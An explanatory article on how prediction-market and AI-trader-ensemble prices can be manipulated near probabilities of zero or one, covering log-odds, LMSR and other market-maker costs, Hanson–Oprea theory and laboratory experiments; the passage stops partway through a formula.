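# Manipulation of prediction markets and AI trader ensembles at probabilities near zero or one

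## How markets turn judgments into probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out depending on a future event, such as an election result, a central bank's decision or an industrial accident. Political forecasters have used these markets for decades, some companies and governments have run their own, and the public now trades on large platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket. People commonly read a contract's price as the probability of the event, and AI models that bet against one another produce prices that can be read the same way. Anyone who would gain from a false probability has a motive to move the price, and a small change matters most when the price is close to zero or one.

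Suppose a serious accident at a plant would cost $1 billion, and $10 million of precautions would prevent it. The precautions are worth buying if the probability of an accident exceeds 1%, so the committee overseeing the plant decides to buy them if the market price passes 1%. If the price is 0.1% but the true probability is 1.1%, the expected loss is $11 million instead of $1 million, and the committee wrongly does nothing. If the price were 50% and the true probability 51%, the error would also be one percentage point, but the expected loss would be $510 million instead of $500 million, and the committee would buy the precautions either way. A contractor who sells the precautions could trigger the purchase by raising the price from 0.1% to just over 1%, which is a tenfold increase but a change of only about 0.9 percentage points.

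Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of differences between probabilities near zero or one. Forecasters often use log-odds instead, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability.

| Probability | Odds, YES to NO | Log-odds | Change in log-odds from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 2.41 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 0.11 |
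| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | infinite |

On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 10%. The scale is also symmetrical, so 99% is as far above even odds as 1% is below. A 99.9% price on "the safeguard will hold" gives the same information as a 0.1% price on "the safeguard will fail" and presents the same difficulties. An extreme price is one below 10 cents or above 90 cents on a $1 contract.

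### The contract and its price

A YES contract pays $1 if the stated event happens and nothing otherwise, while a NO contract pays $1 if the event does not happen. Together they always pay exactly $1, so their prices have to add up to about $1. If the prices added up to 97 cents, a trader could buy both contracts and make 3 cents without risk. When someone on Polymarket buys a contract at 60 cents, another trader puts up the other 40, and the platform holds the money until the question resolves, according to *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) by the data firm Bitquery.

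A trader who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a YES contract to pay 70 cents on average, and so expects to gain by buying at 60 cents, while a trader who thinks it is 50% likely expects to gain by selling at that price. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the money on the two sides balances. The resulting price is a fair estimate of the event's probability if traders are well informed, care only about their average gain, have enough cash, and lose little to fees or to having money tied up until the contract settles. All of these conditions are harder to meet at a price of 0.1 cents than at 50 cents.

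The price balances the dollars on each side, so a price of 60 cents does not mean that 60% of traders expect the event, or that the average trader puts its probability at 60%. A few accounts hold most of the dollars. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of 3.1 million Polymarket wallets (trading accounts), found that the top 1% accounted for 79.2% of the money. In a six-week sample by the Pew Research Center, the median user made 46 trades, and the average trade was worth $6.50.

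Prices formed in this way have a respectable record. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites work in which Kalshi's markets matched or beat professional forecasts of US inflation and output. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, tells investors that prediction markets can sometimes forecast better than polls. This record is little evidence that a price of 0.1% is accurate, because forecasts of rare events take so long to test. Among 300 unrelated contracts at that price, about three would pay out if the true rate were 1%, and most likely none would if the price were right. A few dozen contracts would be too few to distinguish the two cases.

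### Two ways to trade

Most financial exchanges use an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell. A maker posts an offer and a taker accepts one. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept.

Suppose the accident contract trades on a platform that allows prices in tenths of a cent. The last trade was at 0.1 cents, which is also the best offer to buy. Makers offer to sell 2,000 YES contracts at 0.2 cents and another 5,000 at 0.5 cents. A taker who wants 3,000 at once buys 2,000 at the lower price for $4 and 1,000 at the higher price for $5. The makers put up the remaining $2,991 of the possible payout. After this $9 purchase, a website that displays the last traded price would show a fivefold rise in the chance of an accident, from 0.1% to 0.5%. A website that displays the midpoint between the best offers would show a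 rise from 0.15% to 0.3%. The choice of convention would make little difference if the contract traded near 50 cents.

An automated market maker replaces the waiting offers with a formula that always quotes a price and moves it after every trade. A sponsor covers any losses. The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson designed. Its depth depends on a parameter, b. With b at 100 and the price at 50 cents, a trader who buys 10 YES contracts pays $5.12, a little over 51 cents each, and raises the price to 52.5 cents. With b at 1,000, the same purchase would barely move the price.

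Many experiments and some smaller sites use market scoring rules, which Galanis describes as the mechanism that powers today's prediction markets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) points out that Polymarket instead runs an order book. How easily a price moves depends on b and the current price when there is an automated market maker, but in an order book it depends on the offers waiting at that moment, and an obscure contract may have none.

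The "scoring rule" in Hanson's formula assigns points to a stated probability once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by stating the probability he or she believes. The Brier score, the most familiar example, penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The logarithmic score penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

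The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but they penalize errors near zero very differently. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports 0.1% when the truth is 1% loses an average of 0.000081 relative to reporting the truth, less than the 0.0001 lost by reporting 50% when the truth is 51%. A forecaster rewarded by Brier score therefore has almost no reason to estimate the accident's probability accurately. Under the logarithmic score, the average loss from the first error is 0.0141, about seventy times the 0.0002 lost from the second.

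### How AI judgments enter

Some models trade on the public platforms alongside everyone else. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, and later on Polymarket, between January and March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model checked prices and its own holdings, could search the web, and bought or sold, with no more than 15% of its account in any one market. The models' positions were small relative to the money already in the markets, so prices still reflected the judgment of the whole crowd. *Prediction Arena* graded the models by profit, and notes that a purchase at 99 cents is almost no evidence of a model's skill, since the crowd already agrees. A correct purchase at 20 cents is much stronger evidence. By the same logic, a long record of winning 99-cent bets is weak evidence that a trader can tell 99% from 99.9%.

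Other models trade only with one another. In Galanis's main experiment, three models each received a private clue about a yes-or-no question and took turns trading against an LMSR for three, six or nine rounds. No single clue settled the question, but the three together did, so the final price showed whether trading had combined them. This automated market maker suited the experiment because a language model cannot easily wait for someone to accept its offer, and because a shortage of trading partners could not explain a wrong final price. A trader ensemble is a set of forecasting programs with budgets whose bets jointly set a probability. Its price reflects only what its members know, and outsiders cannot correct it unless the operator lets them in.

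A wagering mechanism combines predictions backed by stakes, without any trading. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026), each model submits one prediction and one wager, and the combined forecast is the average of the predictions weighted by the wagers. Once the outcome is known, each model receives its wager multiplied by the difference between its score and a baseline computed from the other models, minus a charge that grows with the square of the wager. A model cannot influence its baseline, so it does best to report its honest prediction whatever the others do. The charge makes its best wager proportional to the advantage it expects to have. In an older design without the charge, a model does best to wager either nothing or the maximum. The proof assumes that participants want the payout, so it gives no protection against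 one who wants to raise the combined forecast and is willing to lose money doing so.

The simplest alternative is to ask several models and take the average or median of their forecasts. This can work well. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which the combined forecasts of 12 models rivalled those of a human crowd on 31 questions. Luo and colleagues object that equal weights assume equally capable models, an assumption that fails when a question needs special knowledge. But equal weights also prevent any model from gaining influence by spending more money.

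When probabilities are near zero, the choice of rule for combining forecasts can determine the decision. Suppose three models put the probability of the accident at 0.1%, 0.1% and 5%, and the third wagers eight times as much as each of the others. The median is 0.1%, the average on the log-odds scale is 0.37%, the plain average is 1.7%, and the wager-weighted average is 4.0%. The committee would buy its precautions under either of the last two rules but not under the first two. If the third model's forecast is higher because it has seen a cracked valve, the median discards the only useful information in the group. If that model is mistaken or hostile, the wager-weighted average gives the most influence to the worst forecaster. In a market, a trader's budget plays a role similar to that of the wager here.

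### Who relies on the prices

News sites already report extreme prices as facts. In October 2026 the financial site 24/7 Wall St. ran the headline *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* and told readers that the figure mattered because traders had bet real money. Some investors have also tied trades to the odds. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a brokerage app whose AI turns a customer's request into fixed rules, for example to buy or sell an investment when the odds of an event change. Once the customer approves a rule, it runs as code. The rule has a threshold, like the committee's, and no one reviews the evidence again when the price crosses it.

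Businesses use the contracts as insurance. *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge* (Gouker, 2026) reproduces a Kalshi marketing email about a property manager in the ski town of Big Sky. He bought NO on the resort opening before November 22, so that the contract would compensate him for lost bookings if the resort opened late. Such a trader may pay more than he thinks the contract is worth.

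Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sport, according to Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). The venture firm a16z crypto counted $123.6 billion in October volume across prediction markets, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). That total is notional, meaning it counts the dollar each contract might pay. Traders paid $22.7 billion in cash. The two measures differ most at low prices, where $1,000 spent at 0.1 cents per contract adds $1 million to the notional total. Volume also includes wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts for no real purpose. Columbia University researchers estimated that it made up an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years, according to Bloomberg's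 *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025).

Money is also spread unevenly across questions. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* reports that the top 1% of events on Polymarket drew 64% of the volume. Radde (2026) reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that all trading on the 2026 US midterm elections came to $2.7 billion. Billions of dollars in monthly turnover therefore don't show that a contract on an accident at one plant has much depth.

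Software accounts for a large part of the trading on Polymarket. Bitquery classed a wallet as machine-run if it placed orders in all 24 hours of some day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Between September 2025 and August 2026, only 0.5% of wallets met this test, but they made 63% of the trades and moved 28% of the money. In August 2026, a machine was on at least one side of 49% of the money matched. The test does not separate language models from simple scripts. Mach-run wallets moved 55% of the money in markets within 15 minutes of settling, but only 16% in markets with more than a week left. A contract on a rare accident would be more than a week from settling for most of its life.

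## What counts as manipulation, and why markets might correct it

Every trade moves the price, whatever the trader's reason, so a wrong price does not prove that anyone manipulated it. The table separates the possible causes of a wrong price, using the contract on a serious accident at the plant as an example.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | Trading in order to move the price itself, for a purpose outside the contract's payoff | The contractor who sells precautions buys YES until the price passes 1% |
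| Outcome manipulation | Changing the event, or the measurement on which the contract pays, to win a bet | A holder of YES damages a valve |
| Resolution manipulation | Changing the ruling on what happened, without changing what happened | A holder of YES persuades the platform to count a small leak as a serious accident |
| Bluffing | Trading to mislead other traders, in order to profit from them later in the same market | A trader who knows the plant is safe buys YES, waits for others to follow, and sells to them at a higher price |
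| Honest error | Trading on a mistaken belief | A trader misreads an inspection report and buys YES |

A price manipulator may be willing to lose his whole stake because he profits elsewhere. The other four all expect to profit from the market itself. When someone manipulates the outcome or the resolution, the contract does pay, so a price that rose beforehand looks like a good forecast. Dai and colleagues study one such case, in which a trader pushes the price of an asset just before a contract on that asset settles.

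In most hard cases, it helps to ask whether the trader would have placed the same order if nobody could see the price. A rich trader who sincerely overestimates the danger at the plant would have, so he is making an honest error, though he can move the price as much as a manipulator can. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that prices lean towards the beliefs of the best-funded traders, who need not be the best informed. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, counts the lasting errors that high-budget bettors create as manipulation. The committee would waste its $10 million either way, but new evidence might change the sincere trader's mind and would not change the contractor's. Wealth can also help a market, as in a model by Siemroth where a few rich traders move the price in the right direction because they have the strongest reasons to pay for information.

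A political campaign that stands to lose money if its candidate loses might buy contracts on the opponent. This is a hedge, because the campaign would be happy to buy them in secret, but the purchase still raises the opponent's price without adding any information about the voters. If the same campaign buys contracts on its own candidate to impress donors, it is manipulating the price. Hedgers probably cause little distortion for now. Macey and Enriques (2026) note that prediction markets have had too little liquidity for hedging, so people who want to manage a risk use options and futures.

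An engineer who has seen a cracked valve and buys YES may be breaking the law or her employment contract, but she moves the price towards the truth and would prefer that nobody noticed her trade. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that informed orders moved prices more in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. A candidate who bets on his own race is harder to classify. He may have seen private polls, want to look strong, or plan to lose on purpose, and his order could look the same to outsiders in each case.

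### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argued that someone like the contractor can make a price more accurate. He buys because he wants a high price, so his orders carry no information about the plant, and informed traders can expect to profit by trading against him. That prospect attracts more of them and gives them a reason to learn more. Their trades push the price back, and because they have learned more than they otherwise would have, the price can end up closer to the truth than if he had stayed away.

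In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that the possibility of manipulators makes prices more accurate on average, across everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know. He accepted that a particular purchase does raise the price if other traders think the buyer may know something and cannot tell how eager he is to manipulate. A committee that acts on one price on one day could therefore still be misled by such a purchase.

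The formal version adapts a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. As *Is Kyle's equilibrium model stable?* (2023) restates it, an asset's value is normally distributed, and one informed trader knows that value. Noise traders, who know nothing about the value, place orders that are also normally distributed. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price to the asset's expected value given that total.

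For a single round of trading, let Σ be the variance of the value before trading and σ the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders.

- Each contract ordered moves the price by √Σ/(2σ).
- The informed trader expects a profit of σ√Σ/2.
- After trading, a variance of Σ/2 remains, so the price has absorbed half of the uncertainty.

The amount of noise, σ, affects the informed trader's profit but not the remaining uncertainty. If noise doubles, he can double his order and stay equally well hidden, so his profit doubles and the price is exactly as accurate as before. In this model, more noise therefore improves accuracy only if the extra profit pays for more research or attracts more informed traders. A second trader with the same information would cut the remaining variance from a half to a third, but the two would compete away part of their profit. If a lone informed trader only just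 covers his research costs, noise has to grow to about 2.1 times its original level before two can each cover theirs.

*The Value of Information* (2026) shows that if market makers break even on average, informed traders' expected profit equals noise traders' expected loss.

Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who has a target price and suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders do not know his target, but they know its average and spread. Suppose they expect him to buy 1,000 contracts. He then has to buy 1,000 just to leave the price unchanged, because the market makers allow for the orders they expect. If he buys 1,400, the extra 400 move the price just as noise would. If he buys none, the market makers see 1,000 fewer orders than they expected, take this for bad news, and lower the price.

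In a one-round version, with p₀ as the starting price, T as his target, T̄ as the target that others expect, λ as the price movement per contract and w as the weight he puts on the penalty, his best order is

2w(T̄ − p₀) + w(T − T̄)/(1 + λw).

The market makers can predict the first term and subtract it, so the average target has no effect on the price. The second term is unpredictable and acts as noise. A wider spread of possible targets adds noise, which increases informed traders' profits. If those traders respond by learning more, the price becomes more accurate.

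This is a theorem within the model, but its conditions are demanding. Hanson and Oprea's own list of them, which a commenter on Overcoming Bias quoted back to Hanson, includes risk-neutral traders, normally distributed values, no trading costs, no budget limits, and a single manipulator whose strength of motive everybody knows. Hanson and Oprea added that one could reasonably question how well such a model fits real markets. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found it unsurprising that traders who know the manipulator's average target can cancel it out, and noted that the result does not apply to market scoring rules such as the LMSR.

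*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) relaxes the conditions by modelling traders who have limited wealth and revise their beliefs when they see the price. In this model, later trades undo only part of a manipulator's effect, though they undo more of it when there are more traders. The rest persists because some traders have mistaken the false price for information.

### The argument at prices near zero or one

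Hanson and Oprea's proof uses a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, but a contract pays either nothing or $1. The proof therefore does not cover a contract at 0.1 cents, and whether each step of the argument holds at that price has to be inferred.

*Strategic Trading with Binary Payoffs* (2026), an unsigned manuscript, solves Kyle's model for a contract that pays 0 or 1 and finds that an order's effect on the price is proportional to p(1 − p). A small order would then move the price about 250 times fewer cents at 0.1% than at 50%, but by the same amount in log-odds. If the manuscript is right, doubling a tiny probability takes no more contracts than an equal log-odds move in the middle of the range.

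The first premise is that the manipulator trades without information. This is true of the contractor, but not of a plant owner who knows about the cracked valve and sells YES to keep the price down. Her orders push the price away from the truth, so they are worse than noise. Even when the manipulator knows nothing, other traders have trouble allowing for his orders if real evidence is rare. Suppose the right price is 5% with evidence of a cracked valve and 0.1% without it. Somebody then places a large order for YES. If the other traders see a 10% chance that the buyer has such evidence, the right price is about 0.6%. If they see a 50% chance, it is about 2.6%. The price passes the committee's threshold of 1% once they put the chance above 18%. Discounting the order protects them against the contractor, but it also means ignoring part of the engineer's warning. Another commenter raised a similar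 problem with Hanson, asking how an insider with genuine evidence can move a price from 65% to 64% if the market can stop a manipulator from moving it to 66%. The reply was that the market can tell them apart on average, but not in a single case.

The second premise, that manipulation raises the return to being informed, holds at probabilities near zero, but the return may be trivial. In the order book described earlier, the contractor could raise the last traded price from 0.1% to 0.5% by buying 3,000 contracts for $9. If the true probability is 0.1%, those contracts are worth $3, so he expects to lose $6. The traders on the other side can expect to win only that $6 from him, which is too little to justify inspecting a plant. One of Hanson and Oprea's conditions, "interior choices of information quantity", excludes this situation because it means that traders always buy at least a little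 information. The $6 would grow if others kept selling and the contractor had to keep buying until the committee met. Informed sellers on a busy platform may also win money from other traders. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi's traders bet too much on YES in markets that mostly settle NO, and that this surplus compensates market makers for their losses to better-informed traders.

The third premise is that informed traders enter the market. A trader who sells YES to the contractor at 0.5 cents must put up 99.5 cents to earn 0.4 cents on average, and loses the whole stake if the accident happens. Risk-neutral traders with unlimited budgets would still make this trade. When the plant owner holds the price at 0.1 cents and the true probability is 1.1%, a trader who buys YES risks 0.1 cents for an average gain of 1 cent, but needs patience because the bet loses about 99 times in 100. Correcting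 an inflated price therefore ties up far more money than correcting a suppressed one.

The conclusion also depends on how accuracy is measured. Kyle-type models use squared error, which, like the Brier score, differs little between a price of 0.1% and one of 1.1%. Average accuracy by this measure could improve across thousands of contracts while the price of the accident contract remained eleven times the true probability.

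In the simulations of *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, a market was harder to manipulate when its traders agreed more closely beforehand. Traders who all know that such plants hardly ever fail may therefore take little notice of one odd purchase.

### A manipulator who does not care about the cost

Huang and Shoham modeled a trader who wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about trading losses. Their example is an assistant professor facing a tenure decision who buys contracts on how often other researchers will cite his paper. In the model, he trades once against a market scoring rule, and then an honest trader with private evidence moves the price. The result depends on how strongly the honest trader suspects him.

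If the honest trader knows that the other trader is a manipulator, she ignores his trade and sets the price by her own evidence, so he can succeed only by trading last. If she suspects nothing, he does best to trade as though he had the strongest possible evidence, and she believes him. If she is unsure, he has to stay believable. Huang and Shoham construct a case in which the strongest evidence hardly ever occurs, so anyone who seems to have it is almost certainly a manipulator. Imitating it leaves the final price near 50%, while imitating slightly weaker evidence takes the price almost to 100%. In equilibrium, he chooses at random which of the few strongest kinds of evidence to imitate. For the accident contract, this suggests that a rise from 0.1% to 2% would convince more people than a rise to 60%, and 2% is more than the contractor needs.

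Their remedy, for markets in which nobody suspects a manipulator, is to limit how far one trader can move the price in a turn. An honest trader with moderate evidence soon reaches the price she believes in and stops short of the limit, which reveals what she knows. A manipulator who imitates extreme evidence keeps moving the price by the full limit. The operator can therefore close the market once all but one of the traders have stopped short of the limit, without waiting for the last one.

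Huang and Shoham simulated markets of two to four traders with limits between 1 and 50 percentage points. With two traders and a small enough limit, the manipulator was the last to finish more than 80% of the time in most settings, compared with 50% without limits. At best, stopping early left the price a tenth as far from the truth as full trading did. The remedy worked best when honest evidence mostly pointed to a low probability and the manipulator wanted a high one, as in the contractor's case. Limits that were too small sometimes made the price less accurate.

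Even the smallest limit tested would let the contractor move the price from 0.1% to 1.1% in one turn. An operator who cares about small probabilities would have to set the limit in log-odds. With a limit of 0.5 per turn, the contractor would need five turns to pass 1%. Early stopping has a more serious drawback: it would close the market before the engineer who has seen the cracked valve had passed on what she knew, because she also has extreme evidence and would also be the last to finish.

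### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, researchers can pay some traders to manipulate the price and then compare it with the best estimate from all the traders' private clues. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reviews the early experiments, most of which found that markets resisted manipulation. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) had people trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the payout. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew which way these traders would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. The price in this experiment was an estimate of a payout, and the experiment did not test small probabilities.

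*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, reports an experiment with an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader got a clue that was right two times in three, and observers who saw only the market guessed the asset's value. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target unrelated to the true value. They tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. Prices were often above 50 even when the clues pointed strongly to 0, so this experiment did not test extreme prices either. In a third experiment, by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz (2010), a robot bought early and sold late regardless of profit. It raised average prices when the asset's value was low and some traders knew this, but it had no significant effect on the last price.

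The human manipulators in these experiments had to pay for their own trading losses, and each could leave the manipulation to the others. Deck and colleagues removed both restraints. Eight traders had 300 units of cash each, and a single manipulator had 1,200, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator knew the asset's true value and was paid only when forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong outcome. Without manipulators, the correlation between average prices and the best estimate was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Forecasters with no earlier experience did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

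This result damages the Hanson–Oprea argument less than it may seem to, because the manipulators knew the answer, which violates the argument's first premise. They also made trading profits in almost 70% of the rounds they took part in, while ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their cash. Honest trading was less profitable when a manipulator was present. Offers still waiting to be accepted remained more reliable than prices. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers, and the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still pointed towards the truth. The forecasters who earned the most relied on that balance and ignored prices.

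The evidence is thin, since a single group of eight traders produced all 20 rounds of the manipulation session. It is also uninformative about extreme prices, because average prices ranged only from 44 to 87 cents without manipulators and from 46 to 72 cents in the session with them, while the best estimate ranged from 1.5% to 98.5%. The market failed to price unlikely events correctly even without manipulators. In three ordinary rounds of the first session, the best estimate was 1.5%, but the average prices were 56, 53 and 44 cents.

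Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, built a market that reached extreme prices. They ran 196 markets over 14 sessions. Eight traders bought and sold three securities, one of which would pay 10 units and the others nothing, and their combined clues identified the winner with certainty. Four managers then watched the prices and voted on a policy. The right policy earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost 400, and the status quo paid a guaranteed 100. In some markets, two of the traders would each gain 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

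When everyone knew that there were no manipulators, the median closing price was 10.00 for the winning security and 0.46 and 1.20 for the losing ones, equivalent to 100, 5 and 12 cents on a $1 contract. The winner had the highest price in 93% of these markets. With manipulators present, that fell to 75% when everyone knew about them and 68% when the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators. The manipulators narrowed the gap between the securities' prices, but they generally could not push the price of the one they favored as high as the winner's. Although these prices were extreme, the traders' clues fully determined the winner, so nobody had to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%.

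Suspicion of manipulation also made managers less willing to follow prices. In markets without manipulators where people thought there might be some, the highest price was still right 95% of the time, but the share of managers' votes that followed it fell from 89% to 76%. Their votes earned an average of 237 units, when following the highest price every time would have earned 374. In markets with manipulators, managers often voted against correct prices, and their votes earned less than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market. Following the highest price would still have earned more than 100. When the highest price was at least four times the next, it was right in 25 of 28 markets with manipulators. The plant's owner might therefore not need to trade at all, because a rumor that somebody is manipulating the accident contract could be enough to make the committee disregard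 a genuine warning.

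## The cost of moving a price near zero or one

If the contractor or the plant's owner trades against an automated market maker, they can calculate beforehand how much it will cost to move the price. Under the LMSR, raising a price that is close to zero costs very little. Lowering it by the same distance in log-odds takes far more cash, although the trader usually gets most of it back.

### The LMSR formula

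Let y be the number of YES contracts that traders have bought from the market maker, and n the number of NO contracts. The LMSR has a cost function, which Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, give for any number of outcomes. For a yes-or-no contract it is

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The YES price, p, is the rate at which C rises as y grows:

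p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The log-odds of the price therefore equal (y − n)/b, so each YES contract raises them by 1/b, whether the price is 0.1% or 50%.

To get the cost of a move, note that the NO price is 1 − p = e^(n/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), so C can also be written as n − b ln(1 − p). A trader who buys only YES leaves n unchanged. Raising the price from p to r therefore costs

b ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

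By the same reasoning C equals y − b ln p, and a trader who buys NO to lower the price from p to r pays

b ln(p/r).

Shabashev (2025), in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, criticizes the LMSR because the cost of raising a price to r grows without limit as r approaches 1, so extreme beliefs take a lot of capital to express. But this only affects trades towards the nearer extreme. Raising a price to r costs at most b ln(1/(1 − r)), which is roughly b times r when r is small. With b at 100, anyone can raise the accident price to 1% for about a dollar, however safe the plant is.

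Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, derived the same amounts from the logarithmic score. A trader who moves the price from p to r receives the new score minus the old one: b ln(r/p) if the event happens and b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not. One of these is negative, and the trader has to show that he can pay it, for example by depositing the money in advance, which is the outlay.

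### What a false price costs on average

The outlay overstates the cost of manipulation, because the contracts may pay. Suppose the price starts at the true probability, p, and a manipulator moves it to r. Weighting the two score differences by their probabilities gives an average loss of

b [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))].

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence, written KL(p, r). It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The formula is the same for upward and downward moves.

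A corrector who knows p and finds the price at r can move it back to p, which reverses the sign of each score difference. The corrector's expected profit therefore equals the manipulator's expected loss, b × KL(p, r). *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) shows that this is the most a trader with that belief can expect to gain. The sponsor's income depends only on where the price starts and ends, so after a full correction the manipulator has in effect paid the corrector. If nobody corrects the price, the sponsor on average keeps the manipulator's loss.

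The price may already be wrong when the manipulator arrives. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) shows that a trade's expected profit is the divergence between the true probability and the price before the trade, minus the divergence after it, with the difference multiplied by b in the LMSR. If the true probability is p, a manipulator who moves the price from s to r therefore loses b × [KL(p, r) − KL(p, s)] on average, and makes money on average if r is closer to p than s is.

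### Raising 0.1% to 1%, and lowering 1% to 0.1%

The table uses b = 100. In each row, the price starts at the true probability, and each trade moves the price by the same amount in log-odds, about 2.31.

| Move | Purchase | Outlay | Net result if the event happens | Net result if it does not | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 231 YES | $0.90 | +$230.26 | −$0.90 | $0.67 |
| 50% to 91% | 231 YES | $171.30 | +$59.87 | −$171.30 | $55.72 |
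| 1% to 0.1% | 231 NO | $230.26 | −$230.26 | +$0.90 | $1.41 |

All three trades involve the same number of contracts. The first is cheap because a YES contract costs an average of 0.4 cents as the probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, compared with 74 cents as it rises from 50% to 91%.

The contractor can therefore spend 90 cents to bring the price to the threshold at which the committee spends $10 million. If correctors push the price back down, he can raise it again for another 90 cents, or a hundred times for about $90.

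The owner who wants to hide a 1% risk needs $230. In 99 cases out of 100 there is no accident, and she gets the money back plus 90 cents. In the remaining case she loses all of it. She puts up about 250 times as much as the contractor, but her average loss is only about twice his. If an accident would bankrupt her company, she may not care about losing another $230.

If the true probability is 1.1%, she also doesn't have to lower the price to 0.1%, only below the committee's threshold. Lowering it from 1.1% to 0.99% takes $10.54 and loses her about 0.6 cents on average, and the committee then wrongly does without the precautions. Her expected loss is so small because KL divergence grows with the square of a small error, whereas the full harm occurs once the price crosses the threshold. The corrector's expected profit is the same 0.6 cents.

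Near one, lowering the price costs less than raising it, the reverse of what happens near zero. If the contract is on "the safeguard will hold", lowering the price from 99.9% to 99% costs 90 cents, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% costs $230.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten AI traders with $100 each traded in an LMSR with b at 100. In that market, lowering a price from 99% to 50% costs $68, while raising it from 50% to 99% costs $391. A trader who spent the full $100 could lower a 99% price to 36%. These figures are at odds with the paper's claim that overturning a confident consensus takes prohibitive capital and that this deters adversaries. The adversaries that held back in the experiment were following a rule to skip trades when the price was strongly against them, so their restraint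 is weak evidence of what a manipulator willing to spend the money would do.

### Two other market makers

Other market-maker formulas give very different costs near zero or one, even when they behave like the LMSR near 50%. Chen and Pennock (2012) derive cost functions for several in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*. Two of them are useful comparisons because, with the same b, they match the LMSR's depth at 50%.

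The first comes from the quadratic scoring rule, which for a yes-or-no question is a rescaled Brier score. Its cost function is

C = (y + n)/2 + (y − n)²/(8b) − b/2,

which gives a YES price of 1/2 + (y − n)/(4b). With b at 100, every contract moves the price by a quarter of a cent, wherever the price is. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes 3.6 YES contracts at an average of 0.55 cents, or 2 cents in all. Going back down takes 3.6 NO contracts at an average of 99.45 cents, or $3.58. In general,

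- raising the price from p to r costs 2b(r² − p²);
- lowering it costs 2b[(1 − r)² − (1 − p)²];
- the average loss is 2b(r − p)² in either direction.

Unlike an LMSR price, a quadratic price can also reach zero after a finite purchase. If the price starts at 1%, buying four NO contracts for $3.98 would lower it to zero, which implies that an accident is impossible.

The second comparison is the constant-product market maker, which holds a pool of YES and NO contracts and keeps the product of the two quantities fixed. As Shabashev explains, a trader's cash first becomes equal numbers of YES and NO contracts. Someone who wants YES puts the NO contracts into the pool and takes out as many YES contracts as the fixed product allows. If the pool holds u YES and v NO contracts, the YES price is v/(u + v), because whichever contract is scarcer in the pool costs more. Setting the product uv to b²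 gives

u = b√((1 − p)/p) and v = b√(p/(1 − p)).

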